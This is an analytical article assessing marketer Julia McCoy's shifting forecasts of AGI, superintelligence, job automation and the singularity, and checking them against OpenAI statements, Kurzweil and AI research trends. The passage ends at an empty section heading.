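# Julia McCoy's forecasts of imminent AGI and the technological singularity

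## Who Julia McCoy is and how she presents AI

Julia McCoy is an American marketer, author and entrepreneur who predicts the near arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2024 she founded First Movers, a company that sells AI training and consulting. She also runs a YouTube channel where a digital clone of her presents AI news. Her viewers and customers are mostly business owners, marketers and people wondering what will happen to their jobs. She forecasts when AI will reach human level, how soon superintelligence will follow, and when machines will take over paid work. She gives dates for several of these forecasts, including 2025 for an "automation cliff" in office jobs.

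### From human writers to an AI clone

McCoy spent the first decade of her career running Express Writers, a content agency she started in 2011. It grew to about 100 freelancers, who wrote web pages and blog posts for companies. According to They Got Acquired, a site that profiles company sales, the agency took in $5 million over its first ten years, and McCoy sold it for a seven-figure sum in September 2021.

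Early in 2023 she joined Content at Scale, which made an AI writing tool for marketers. She started as vice president of marketing and became president about three months later, as she told the marketing consultant John Jantsch that year in his podcast interview *The Great Shift*. She left in 2024 after falling out with the founder over the product. She gave her side of the dispute in Povolni's podcast interview *Julia McCoy / Founder. Ai Leader. World's First 100K YouTube AI Clone*, recorded in February 2026, saying she thought a $200 bundle of several language models could not survive once a single general model did the same work for $20 a month. Her next company was First Movers.

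The clone first appeared on her channel in December 2024. McCoy made its face with HeyGen, a video avatar service, and its voice by giving two hours of her audiobook recordings to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service. She appeared at the end of the first video to tell viewers they had been watching a copy, and she recalls that it kept viewers watching better than anything before it. The clone then took over, and many subscribers left. Viewing rose again around July 2025. Her guest biography for Povolni's show lists 250,000 subscribers and 2 million views a month. These figures are her own, and she told Povolni that her AI copywriter had written the biography.

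AI writes the channel's scripts too. By early 2026, McCoy would choose a topic and give it to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in a project containing what she calls "all my viral content". Claude wrote the script, she made a few edits, and a small human team produced the video. A striking phrase on the channel may therefore be Claude's, modelled on material that had already drawn views. It is fair to hold McCoy to what she publishes under her name, but the wording is weaker evidence of how confident she privately is than if she had written it herself.

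### A forecast she set out to disprove

In 2026, McCoy recalled that Joe Pulizzi, the founder of the Content Marketing Institute and a man she calls her hero, had commented on one of her articles in 2017 that software would replace all human writing by 2020. She said she took a screenshot and resolved to prove him wrong. For the next few years she tested automatic writing tools and kept finding them "garbage". Pulizzi's comment may have been on the Content Marketing Institute's *How much will the evolving landscape of AI impact content creation?* (2017), in which McCoy described how the Associated Press used software to produce 3,700 company earnings stories a quarter.

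The date in this story does not match what she wrote nearer the time. In *The Future of SEO & Content*, a Search Engine Journal article from about September 2018, she quoted Pulizzi as predicting that software would generate most content in 10 years, and that in 20 years people would wonder why they had wasted so much time on it. He ended by saying he saw no other way around this. She recalled nearly the same closing words in 2026, so it is probably the same comment. In 2021 she gave his deadline as "this decade". A forecast that human writing would vanish by 2020 was plainly wrong, but a forecast about most content by 2028 cannot be judged yet.

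In 2018, McCoy wrote in Search Engine Journal that AI might eventually replace writers, but she thought it could take hundreds of years. In 2021, she told clients about the sale of the agency in her letter *Farewell but Not Goodbye*. She had tried tools built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and found some of them useful for outlines. She wrote of Pulizzi's prediction, "I don't see it happening." She thought AI could aid the writing process "but never replace it".

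According to the 2026 guest biography, McCoy sold the agency "because she saw the disruption coming". On air, she said she had a gut feeling that she should sell, even as she kept calling AI writing garbage in public. This is possible, since the owner of an agency that sells human writing has good reason to keep such a hunch out of a letter to clients. But she told They Got Acquired that she sold because she had spent ten years in the job and felt the strain of being responsible for 100 people. She added that she had wanted to sell since 2017 and had waited for a better price. She did advise other founders to ask whether new technology would replace them, though by then she was president of an AI writing company.

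The later record suggests that McCoy came around to AI late rather than recognizing its potential early. She told Jantsch that she was still calling AI garbage on a conference stage after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Qwoted's *Julia McCoy*, a profile page for journalists, describes her as the "anti-AI writer" for much of 2022. In her newsletter biography, she dates her discovery of AI to 2023. She changed her mind after a tool reproduced her own workflow, including sources and links, and wrote a 2,000-word article in five minutes.

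McCoy's first public forecast about AI was that it would not replace writers. That forecast has held up poorly. The present owners of Express Writers report that many clients no longer needed human writers for quick tasks once generative AI arrived. To her credit, she reversed herself within months, when a product persuaded her. Her private hunch in 2021 can't be counted for or against her, since she seems to have told nobody until it had come true.

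### Four claims that share one headline

Four terms with different meanings recur in McCoy's material. AGI refers to AI that can perform a broad range of tasks at a human level. In *When Will AGI Happen?*, a 2024 article on her company's site, McCoy defines it much as above and contrasts it with narrow AI that plays chess or drives a car. Definitions differ in how wide the range of tasks must be, so two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

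Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast to foresee, although the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a merging of human and machine intelligence.

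Any of these could happen without some of the others. A company might build AGI and progress might still be slow, because experiments would still need chips, electricity and time. Superintelligence might come from decades of ordinary engineering, without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion needs only systems that are very good at AI research, so it could begin before AGI, by most definitions, while those systems were still poor at much of what people do. Even fast change might be foreseeable.

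McCoy's headlines tend not to distinguish between the four. One of her newsletters has the subject line *OpenAI just gave us the AGI date*, and the video it advertises promises the "EXACT" date for AGI. That date is March 2028, but in the body of the newsletter McCoy describes it as the month when OpenAI expects fully automated AI research to begin. She then places the intelligence explosion "beyond that", and writes of AI that "accelerates beyond human comprehension", which is close to a description of the singularity. Anyone checking the forecast in April 2028 will first have to decide which of these it was about.

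The same thing happens in the episode descriptions of her podcast *Julia McCoy*, an audio version of the channel. In March 2025 she asked whether AGI would come "by 2025" and, a few lines later, announced a "vertical asymptote", saying that breakthroughs that once took years now arrived in days. She was responding to OpenAI's release of a cheaper reasoning model and a research tool. Both were real advances, but neither measured any of the four things.

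### Abundance, and who gets there first

McCoy introduces the podcast with her belief in "the greatest age of abundance in the history of humanity". In the 2024 article, she wrote that AGI would automate production, make goods and services far cheaper, and raise living standards even for the poor. People who lost their jobs might live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and she wrote that society would have to share the gains fairly. She also expected AGI to help with disease and ageing.

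Her second theme is freedom from work. Her newsletter biography calls humanity's "own liberation" the great opportunity of AI and says she studies how people can free themselves "from the mundane". One podcast episode follows an imagined woman called Sarah through a day in 2030. Sarah lives on a basic income and a share in automated farms and power plants, and spends her time on learning and community projects. McCoy presented this as a middle way between utopia and dystopia. In another episode, she argued that losing jobs might let people stop being "human doings".

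The third theme is the advantage of moving first, which is also in the company's name. Abundance may eventually reach everyone, but McCoy expects people who adopt AI early to do much better in the meantime than those who wait. She tells newsletter readers that the window for a first-mover advantage is closing, and asks podcast listeners whether they want to be "a first mover, not a casualty". These themes are somewhat in tension, because if machines are about to make everyone comfortable, it is not obvious why a small business has to hurry.

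### Does "accelerationist" fit?

An accelerationist believes that faster AI development is good and that nobody should slow it. The Independent reports that for some supporters of the effective accelerationism movement, it simply means opposing burdensome regulation and "doomers" who want sharp curbs on AI. Some of McCoy's language sounds accelerationist, as when she greeted those OpenAI releases as "the acceleration we've been waiting for".

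Other parts of her work do not fit the label well. In the 2024 article, McCoy called it vital to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. She called the thought of an AI that regards human life as insignificant "chilling", asked whose values such a system should follow, and called for safeguards and governance as AI grows more powerful. In March 2025, after viewers asked how anyone would survive the years before the abundance, she called herself a "rational optimist" and admitted that the transition "terrifies me too".

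That same month McCoy devoted an episode to Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and his prediction that constant surveillance would keep citizens on their best behaviour. She warned that Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure, could centralise power to an unprecedented degree, and she urged listeners to protect their privacy and demand transparency. Four months later she and the clone appeared on Dr. Phil's podcast. The programme's blurb, reproduced in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of julia mccoy*, describes them explaining why AI "is nothing to fear". The wording is the programme's, but it shows how her message can come across without her cautions.

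By 2026 she had become more pessimistic. She told Povolni that she was "not really an AGI utopian anymore", and that most of her YouTube audience did not know this yet. In March 2025 she had been hopeful about basic income and saw a planned American sovereign wealth fund as a first step towards it. A year later she expected it to come through digital identity and total surveillance. She advised learning AI now, earning as much as possible, and being ready to get out if the systems ever became conscious. She tied the surveillance warning to claims, made without evidence, about a bioengineered pandemic and a plan for depopulation. The worry about concentrated power does not depend on those claims, and she had voiced it without them a year earlier.

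McCoy neither calls herself an accelerationist nor argues against regulation as such in the 2024 article, the newsletter, the podcast descriptions of early 2025 or the 2026 interview. When she covered a Senate proposal to punish Americans for using the Chinese model DeepSeek, she asked her audience about a ban and gave no answer of her own. She also takes no position in these texts on a pause, which has been under debate since October 2025. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that scientists, policymakers and actors called that month for a halt to superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. "Accelerationist" is an outsider's word for her enthusiasm and should not be taken to imply a policy position.

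### What First Movers sells

McCoy has a direct financial interest in people believing that AGI is close. She ends her newsletter about the AGI date by inviting readers to join First Movers Labs, her online school, and to book a strategy call about consulting. Many of the podcast descriptions end similarly. In the description of the episode where she forecast the end of human resources and administrative jobs, she invited companies still ignoring the "tsunami" to message her.

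McCoy told Povolni that advertising on the channel brought in $9,000 to $15,000 a month, sponsorships perhaps $30,000 to $40,000, and the school about $100,000. She thought that consulting, where a single project can cost $60,000, might reach $300,000 to $500,000. The videos earn little by themselves, and their main commercial value is the customers they bring. Her clone is also a demonstration, since First Movers teaches clients to build their own. In her defence, McCoy says that she turns down 19 of every 20 sponsors because she would not recommend their tools, and that she waits to see how a new product performs before reporting on it.

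An interest like this is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not refute it. People often go into a business because they already believe in it, and McCoy says she joined Content at Scale after its tool convinced her. Still, her public forecasts have matched what she was selling at both stages of her career. She said machines were centuries away from replacing human writing when she was selling it, and she now sells AI training and says the time to prepare has nearly run out. The first forecast was badly wrong in the direction that suited her business. The second should be checked for the opposite error, dates that are too early.

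## What she predicted, and for which dates

In 2024, McCoy had no date for AGI. Her article *When Will AGI Happen?* concludes that "no one knows for sure". The page is undated, but it calls 2029 "a mere five years from now", so she wrote it in 2024. She reports several dates from other people. Kurzweil expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2029 and to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. She says OpenAI has a target of four years. She also writes that many experts now think AGI could come within a decade, whereas a few years earlier the usual guess was about 50 years. She leans towards Kurzweil's view without adopting his date, and calls his past predictions "remarkably accurate".

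McCoy stayed cautious until about the end of 2024. That October she launched the podcast *Leaders of AI* with the automation commentator David Shapiro (McCoy and Shapiro, 2024), and at first the boldest claims came from guests. In November one guest, a former military operator, argued that AGI already existed and was being rolled out slowly. Another predicted that AI agents would replace virtual assistants within two years. On 6 December McCoy hosted an episode billed as a critical look at AGI timelines that would cut through the hype from the big laboratories.

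Four weeks later, McCoy and Shapiro gave their own timetable in the description of their 4 January 2025 episode. They expected autonomous agents to transform every industry in 2025, followed by mass deployment of robots in 2026 and "the dawn of superintelligence by 2027". They took OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, as the sign that AI was advancing far faster than people in the industry had expected.

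### The cliff, the robots and superintelligence

McCoy gave the fullest version of this timetable on her own podcast on 23 February 2025. In the episode's description, she predicted an automation cliff in 2025, when administrative jobs would face "overnight extinction" as AI agents and swarms of cooperating agents took over the work. In the same year, human managers at Fortune 500 companies would begin overseeing AI "employees". Humanoid robots would follow in 2026, along with simpler utility robots for $2,000. In 2027, AI would cross a "superintelligence threshold" through a feedback loop of self-improvement that no corporation could control.

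She based this on three trends. Under scaling laws, a model's performance improves predictably with the data and computing power used to train it. Inference-time compute is the extra work a model does on a problem before it answers. Distillation trains one model on the output of another. McCoy describes it as AIs teaching "smarter successors", though developers more often use it to make a smaller, cheaper model that comes close to its teacher. All three trends are real and were good reasons to expect better models, but they don't establish the years 2025, 2026 and 2027, and they are even weaker evidence of how quickly companies would reorganise their offices.

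McCoy's overall timetable is the most consistent part of her record, but her dates for individual events changed, sometimes within days. On 23 February she predicted that administrative jobs would disappear in 2025. On 25 February she said by 2026, and on 7 March she returned to 2025. On 26 February she introduced listeners to OpenAI's Operator, an early version of the kind of agent that was supposed to replace office workers by the end of the year. Operator could book reservations and shop in a web browser, but she noted that it cost $200 a month, worked only in the United States and sometimes needed a person's guidance.

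McCoy's date for AGI changed more. On 20 February, she expected it in OpenAI's unreleased GPT-5. By 8 March, she said it was months away. In the later newsletter about OpenAI's "AGI date", which is undated but followed an OpenAI livestream in late October 2025, she put it in March 2028. She now expected the intelligence explosion some time after that, although in February she had expected the feedback loop of self-improvement in 2027. Both dates had moved later, but she didn't mention the change and told readers that their window for a first-mover advantage was closing "faster than anyone predicted". She also promised advice on preparing "before the automation cliff hits in 2025", with about two months of 2025 left. That may be old copy that nobody updated.

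In February 2026 she did not give Povolni a year for AGI. She thought adoption was "so far behind the technology" and that most people were a long way from understanding how agents could run a workflow. She still spoke of a time "when AI takes all the jobs", and she expected some form of universal basic income, again without giving a date. Another host, Dylan Curious, reports in *Julia McCoy Podcast*, an undated newsletter about a conversation with her, that she thought an American basic income was highly likely by 2035.

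In order of publication, with the undated items last, the forecasts run as follows.

| Published | Event | Deadline | Who makes the claim | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI surpasses human intelligence | 2029 | McCoy, reporting Kurzweil | Company article |
| 2024 | AGI | Unknown, perhaps within a decade | McCoy, partly reporting experts | Company article |
| 4 Jan 2025 | Agents in every industry, mass robot deployment, superintelligence | 2025, 2026, 2027 | McCoy and Shapiro assert it | Podcast description |
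| 20 Feb 2025 | AGI, in the unreleased GPT-5 | Already here | McCoy asserts it | Podcast description |
| 23 Feb 2025 | Automation cliff in administrative jobs | 2025 | McCoy asserts it | Podcast description |
| 23 Feb 2025 | Fortune 500 managers oversee AI "employees" | 2025 | McCoy asserts it | Podcast description |
| 23 Feb 2025 | Humanoid robots and $2,000 utility robots | 2026 | McCoy asserts it | Podcast description |
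| 23 Feb 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 | McCoy asserts it, citing insiders | Podcast description |
| 25 Feb 2025 | AGI | 2027 or sooner | McCoy, reporting "experts" | Podcast description |
| 25 Feb 2025 | AGI | Already here | McCoy, in a quotation with no speaker | Podcast description |
| 25 Feb 2025 | All administrative jobs vanish | 2026 | McCoy, with "could" | Podcast description |
| 7 Mar 2025 | All human resources jobs vanish | 2025 | McCoy asserts it, then writes "could" | Podcast description |
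| 7 Mar 2025 | All human work vanishes | 2100, or about 2060 if 40 years early | McCoy, with "could" | Podcast description |
| 8 Mar 2025 | AGI | "Months", perhaps 2025 | McCoy asserts "months" and asks about 2025 | Podcast description |
| 13 Mar 2025 | AI outranks every human programmer | 2025 | McCoy, reporting OpenAI | Podcast description |
| 14 Mar 2025 | Three phases, from the loss of "forgivable jobs" to a basic income | 2024 to 2035 | McCoy asserts it | Podcast description |
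| Late 2025 | AI "research interns", then fully automated AI research | September 2026, March 2028 | McCoy, reporting OpenAI | Newsletter |
| Undated | Universal basic income in the United States | 2035 | Dylan Curious, reporting McCoy | Another host's newsletter |
| Undated | An AI system advising the US government | "Coming years", 90% likely | Dylan Curious, reporting McCoy | Another host's newsletter |

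McCoy gives no year of her own for the singularity in any of these texts. The closest she comes is placing an intelligence explosion sometime after March 2028. Anyone who credits her with a singularity date is probably mistaking one of her AGI or superintelligence dates for one.

Her forecast for the end of human work is hard to reconcile with the others. On 7 March she wrote that all human work could vanish by 2100 but that events were running 40 years ahead of schedule, which implies about 2060. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, people would still have jobs for three decades alongside machines far better than they are at practically everything. Laws, costs or a preference for dealing with humans might explain that. She doesn't explain it in the description, and she may have taken the two dates from different places.

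### Turning a headline into a test

Most of these claims must be clarified before anyone can judge whether they were right. A testable forecast has an event that people could agree had happened, a deadline, a level of confidence, and a speaker who takes responsibility for it. The video title *OpenAI Just Revealed the EXACT Date for AGI* is a useful example because it seems to have most of these.

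The predicted event is hard to define because the newsletter's date is for fully automated AI research, which is narrower than AGI. A workable definition would be that OpenAI has a system that can take a research question, design and run the experiments, and write up the result without human researchers. The deadline is 31 March 2028.

McCoy writes that OpenAI "expects" this and adds, "This isn't speculation." She gives no probability, but a reader can fairly take her to mean that it is very likely. Her confidence matters when judging the result, because being wrong at 90% is a worse mistake than being wrong at 55%. The forecast is OpenAI's, and McCoy vouches for it. If the date passes and no such system exists, OpenAI will have missed a target, and McCoy will have been wrong to present that target as an exact date.

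Put together, McCoy's claim, relayed from OpenAI, is that OpenAI will very likely have a system able to do AI research without human researchers by the end of March 2028. People could disagree about whether a human who picks the research question counts as a researcher, but they could settle that in advance. The claim no longer includes AGI, the word that drew people to the video.

The coding forecast of 13 March 2025 is more specific, with an event, a deadline and a speaker. McCoy reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that its models had climbed from about one millionth to the top 50 in a global ranking, and she gives first place as the projection for that year. She then stretches this into a claim that AI coders "could surpass all humans". Rankings of this kind come from programming contests, where the problems are short and a computer can check the answers, while much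 of a programmer's work takes longer and is harder to check.

Other forecasts are worded too loosely to check. McCoy's statement that all administrative jobs "could" vanish by 2026 is consistent with either outcome. "AGI by 2025?" is a question, so it commits her to nothing. In the same line she does claim that AGI is months away and not decades, but she doesn't say how many months. Her forecast of human managers overseeing AI "employees" in the Fortune 500 might mean one company or all 500, and people would have to agree on what counts as an AI employee.

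Her deadlines are also imprecise. "By 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends, and in the February version McCoy calls the episode a guide to "the next 36 months", which runs into February 2028. The fairest reading puts each deadline at the end of the named year, which also fits her use of "by 2025" in texts she posted during 2025.

The podcast descriptions never define AGI, although McCoy's 2024 article did. In the description for 20 February 2025, she said AGI had arrived, on the grounds that GPT-5 exceeded "human benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, and a model can beat people on many benchmarks while failing at ordinary work. OpenAI had not released GPT-5, so her listeners couldn't try it. In the same description she calls human creativity, empathy and strategy "irreplaceable", although strategy at least seems to fall within her 2024 definition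 of AGI.

Five days later, McCoy said that experts expected AGI by 2027 or sooner, and also that "AGI is already here—we just haven't noticed yet." Both claims can be true if the experts use a strict definition of AGI and the second claim uses a loose one. But McCoy gives neither definition, and almost any evidence is compatible with an AGI that nobody has noticed. Only the 2027 forecast can be checked, and only after someone defines AGI.

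### How far to trust the record

The episode descriptions for her podcast run from 14 February to 14 March 2025, when the feed stops at episode 17. She told Povolni that her channel had more than 300 videos by early 2026, so the cluster of forecasts in those four weeks doesn't show that she made more of them then than later. She may have given other dates on video in the summer of 2025, or retracted some of these.

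The posting dates are also an unreliable guide to when McCoy spoke. The podcast episode of 8 March is about two products that OpenAI released around the start of February, but she says they came out "this week", so the original video was probably about five weeks older. If other episodes had similar delays, she may have called AGI "months" away before, not after, she announced that it had arrived. The delay also makes it harder to check whether a prediction came before the event it seems to predict.

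A machine probably drafted at least some of the video descriptions, perhaps from transcripts of the videos. In the description from 7 March 2025, McCoy warned that all human resources jobs could vanish "by next year (yes, 2025)", though the same description discusses an order President Trump signed in 2025. The phrase may be left over from 2024, since she also wrote that she had been warning about the cliff for over a year. Further down is the heading "Key Topics (In Your Voice)", which reads like a chatbot's reply to a request for text in the user's own style. Two other descriptions call the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "AR1", an easy mistake for automatic transcription.

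A single phrase such as "overnight extinction" is weak evidence of what she predicts, as it is in the video scripts that Claude writes for her. She gave the same sequence of agents, robots and superintelligence, with the same three years, on two podcasts seven weeks apart, so it is safe to treat it as her forecast. The claim about GPT-5 rests on one description.

Second-hand accounts require even more caution. Two hosts paraphrase McCoy throughout an unsigned audio summary of her three-year forecast, so their wording is not evidence of hers. Dylan Curious spoke to her, but he also gives her views in his own words. His newsletter contains the only numerical probability in the record, the 90% chance of an AI system advising the US government "within the coming years", which sets no deadline. The basic income forecast has a deadline of 2035, consistent with the three phases McCoy described on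 14 March 2025, which also end that year with a basic income.

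## Whether her sources support the dates

McCoy rarely presents a date as her own calculation. She usually credits it to sources that should know more than she does, such as OpenAI, Kurzweil or unnamed insiders, or to a trend in the technology. March 2028 is the easiest date to check, because the two men she credits with it stated it publicly.

### March 2028

On 28 October 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Pachocki said the company's internal goal was to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could speed up its human researchers by using a great deal of computing power. It also wanted a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could carry out larger projects on its own. He warned that the company might be quite wrong about these dates. Altman called both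 milestones "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

These were goals, but the two men also thought they would probably reach them. Pachocki believed the intern was quite close. Altman, explaining why OpenAI would need even more data centres, said he expected the research to succeed. McCoy overstates a little when she writes that OpenAI "expects" automated research by March 2028, but her reading is defensible. A reporter at The Information also called the March 2028 goal a "very specific prediction".

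A viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki replied that people would look back on these years as the transition, and that progress had turned out to be more continuous than OpenAI once imagined. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028, and define what that meant, than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. McCoy presented this as the date for AGI, although Altman had offered it as a substitute for one. The mistake is easy to make, since he was answering a question about AGI. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* has "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028", although the article says that such a system would not be full AGI.

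McCoy's other changes are harder to excuse. She left out every caveat. She also listed the intelligence explosion as the next stage of the roadmap that Altman and Pachocki had "laid out", but it was not on their schedule. The closest they came was a remark that the world might want to study the risks together before AI began improving itself. Altman's forecast for the years after 2028 was "who knows". Pachocki did say he thought superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away. McCoy's newsletter omits this estimate, which is much less precise than the 2027 date she had given in February.

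She also wrote that, once AI research was automated, progress would be "limited only by compute power". Compute is a major constraint, though, since Altman had just told viewers that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of infrastructure, costing about $1.4 trillion over many years.

OpenAI has since kept the March 2028 date but described the goal in different ways. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from full automation. But in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its intern goal and reported strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that researcher as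 a system that could set its own research questions.

### The four-year deadline

McCoy seems to have made a similar mistake in 2024. In *When Will AGI Happen?*, she wrote that OpenAI had a four-year target for creating AGI that shares human values. She named no source, but the most likely one is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team to work out how people could steer and control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve that problem and set no deadline for building the AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

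If this was her source, she presented the deadline for a safety method as the deadline for the technology it was meant to make safe. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that it used the term "superintelligence" instead of "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop.

Her reading has some support, though. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have it do much of the work. To finish by mid-2027, OpenAI would have needed that researcher some time earlier, and some people would call it AGI. The plan therefore implies that OpenAI hoped for something close to AGI within four years. OpenAI also said that it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

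OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time to the problem, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that. Their account is a reason to be careful with company goals.

### Kurzweil

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he predicts the singularity by 2045. He argues from the falling price of computing. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the amount of computation a dollar buys, after inflation, had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months, and the trend continued as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and chips.

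Predicting human-level AI from the falling price of computing requires two more assumptions, an estimate of how much computation human thinking takes and the belief that somebody will write software that uses that much computation well. The price trend can't establish either. Still, Ray Kurzweil's prediction looks more plausible now than when he made it, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more computing power. He recalls that most of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought AGI would take a century. He told Science Friday that it would probably arrive before 2029.

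He also has a broader "law of accelerating returns", which he supports with a chart of milestones, from the first life to modern technology, arriving faster and faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, objects that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. Anyone listing milestones today is likely to include more from the recent past because people know more about it.

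McCoy called Kurzweil's predictions "remarkably accurate" without mentioning that their accuracy is disputed. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86%, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates are much lower. Many of his forecasts are vague enough that the score depends on who marks them. Some have come true. In 1990 he said that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. But in 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, and it can't. In 2024 he predicted that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived, and a year later he changed the date to 2032.

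Kurzweil's forecasts would not support McCoy's timeline for the singularity even if his record were perfect. He uses the word for people merging with AI and expanding their intelligence a million-fold. He calls 2045 a conservative estimate but has kept to it. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis pressed him on why it was so far off, and asked whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said no, and that growth would be exponential, though he granted that this might look similar. *Will Humans Merge With AI?*, an undated article by McCoy on her company's site, reports both of his dates correctly and includes his critics' doubts. Kurzweil is a reasonable source for AGI around 2029, but he does not support an intelligence explosion soon after March 2028, and he puts the singularity 18 years after McCoy's date for superintelligence.

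### Three methods and a feedback loop

McCoy's forecast of superintelligence by 2027 requires faster progress than Kurzweil's curve predicts. In February 2025, she based her forecast on scaling laws, inference-time compute and distillation.

Researchers find scaling laws by training models of different sizes and measuring how badly each one predicts text that was not in its training data. The error falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, so a laboratory can train small models and estimate the error of a much larger one. But each further improvement takes far more computing power. If ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, halving the error takes about a million times as much. A lower error usually goes with better performance on other tasks, but turning the curve into a date also requires knowing how fast companies will add computing power, which people can estimate,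 and how low the error must be before a model can run an office or outthink a scientist, which nobody knows.

With more inference-time compute, a model might write out a long chain of reasoning and correct its own mistakes, or try a problem many times and choose the most common answer. Pachocki said on the livestream that developers could still increase inference-time compute by "orders and orders of magnitude", and that it would be worth using whole data centres on important scientific problems. Compute can rise much faster than the score. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute.

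The hosts of the audio summary claim that distillation makes the student model exponentially smarter than its teacher. This is wrong, because a student that only copies its teacher learns only from the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

A new model can overtake an old one if developers add information the old one lacked. They can have the old model attempt thousands of mathematics problems, discard the wrong solutions and train the new model on the rest. Checking the answers provides the extra information. This works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, and less well for business strategy. McCoy's podcast page is closer to this explanation than the audio summary is. McCoy (2025), in *AI, AGI & The Future of Work*, attributes progress in coding to "verifiable rewards", or rewards for answers that a computer can check.

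Together these methods could form a loop in which a better model thinks for longer, finds better solutions, and supplies the training data for its successor. It may also help with the research itself. Part of this is already happening. Fortune reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, though this figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

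Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly each new step gets harder. *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates the usual argument with a first AGI that takes people 30 years to build and a successor that would take them 60. If the first AGI works 60 times faster than people, it builds the successor in a year, and the explosion has begun. But if it makes research only one and a half times faster, the successor takes 40 years, longer than the first one took, even though AI is improving AI. McCoy estimates neither the speed-up nor the difficulty, so she cannot derive 2027 from the argument.

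Others have used the same idea to predict very different dates. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that a machine able to design a better machine would probably arrive by 1978. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. The loop may well be possible and is a serious reason to expect fast progress, but no particular date follows from it.

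### From test scores to general ability

McCoy and Shapiro cited o3 as evidence for their 2025 timetable. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids changing. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for a machine that has only memorised its training data, so o3's score was good evidence that models could now handle some unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence of general ability. François Chollet, who designed the test, said o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles. On the next version of the test, in 2025, o3 scored about 3%, although newer models have since done far better.

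The programming rank that McCoy took from Altman has a similar weakness, because contest problems are much shorter than most of a programmer's work. Pachocki used a programming olympiad as an example of the tasks models could do that take people about five hours. A programmer may spend months on one system, and must often find out what the customer wants before writing any code. In the episode description where she gives the rank, McCoy also reports Altman's view that AI would augment engineers rather than replace them, and she calls high-level design "priceless". So her summary doesn't support the "surpass all humans" line at the top.

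Higher scores are still some evidence of when AGI might arrive. Pachocki said that AI's milestones, from chess and Go to language and mathematics, were coming closer together. He no longer treats any one of them as the arrival of AGI, but he thinks they give a rough idea of how many years remain. Using milestones this way is sensible and gives a range of years. It can't justify McCoy's announcement that AGI had arrived because an unreleased model beat "human benchmarks".

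### Forty years ahead of what?

McCoy claims that events are running "40 years ahead of schedule" but doesn't say what schedule she means, and no source for the claim has turned up. The figure may come from her own 2024 article, where she wrote that predictions for AGI had moved from about 50 years away to within a decade, a difference of about 40 years.

Another possible source is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked AI researchers in 2022 when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2164. A year later the date was 2116, or 48 years sooner, which fits the "40 to 50 years" in the audio summary. If this is the source, it poorly supports a forecast of 2027, because even the revised date is in the next century. When asked about tasks instead of jobs, the researchers gave much earlier dates, which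 moved by only 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. Because the answers depend so heavily on wording, they are a weak basis for saying that AI is ahead of schedule.

In either case, the new date reflects a change of opinion. Forecasters who bring a date forward by 40 years have admitted that their earlier forecast was wrong, and the new one may also be wrong, whether too early or too late.

### The people who run the labs

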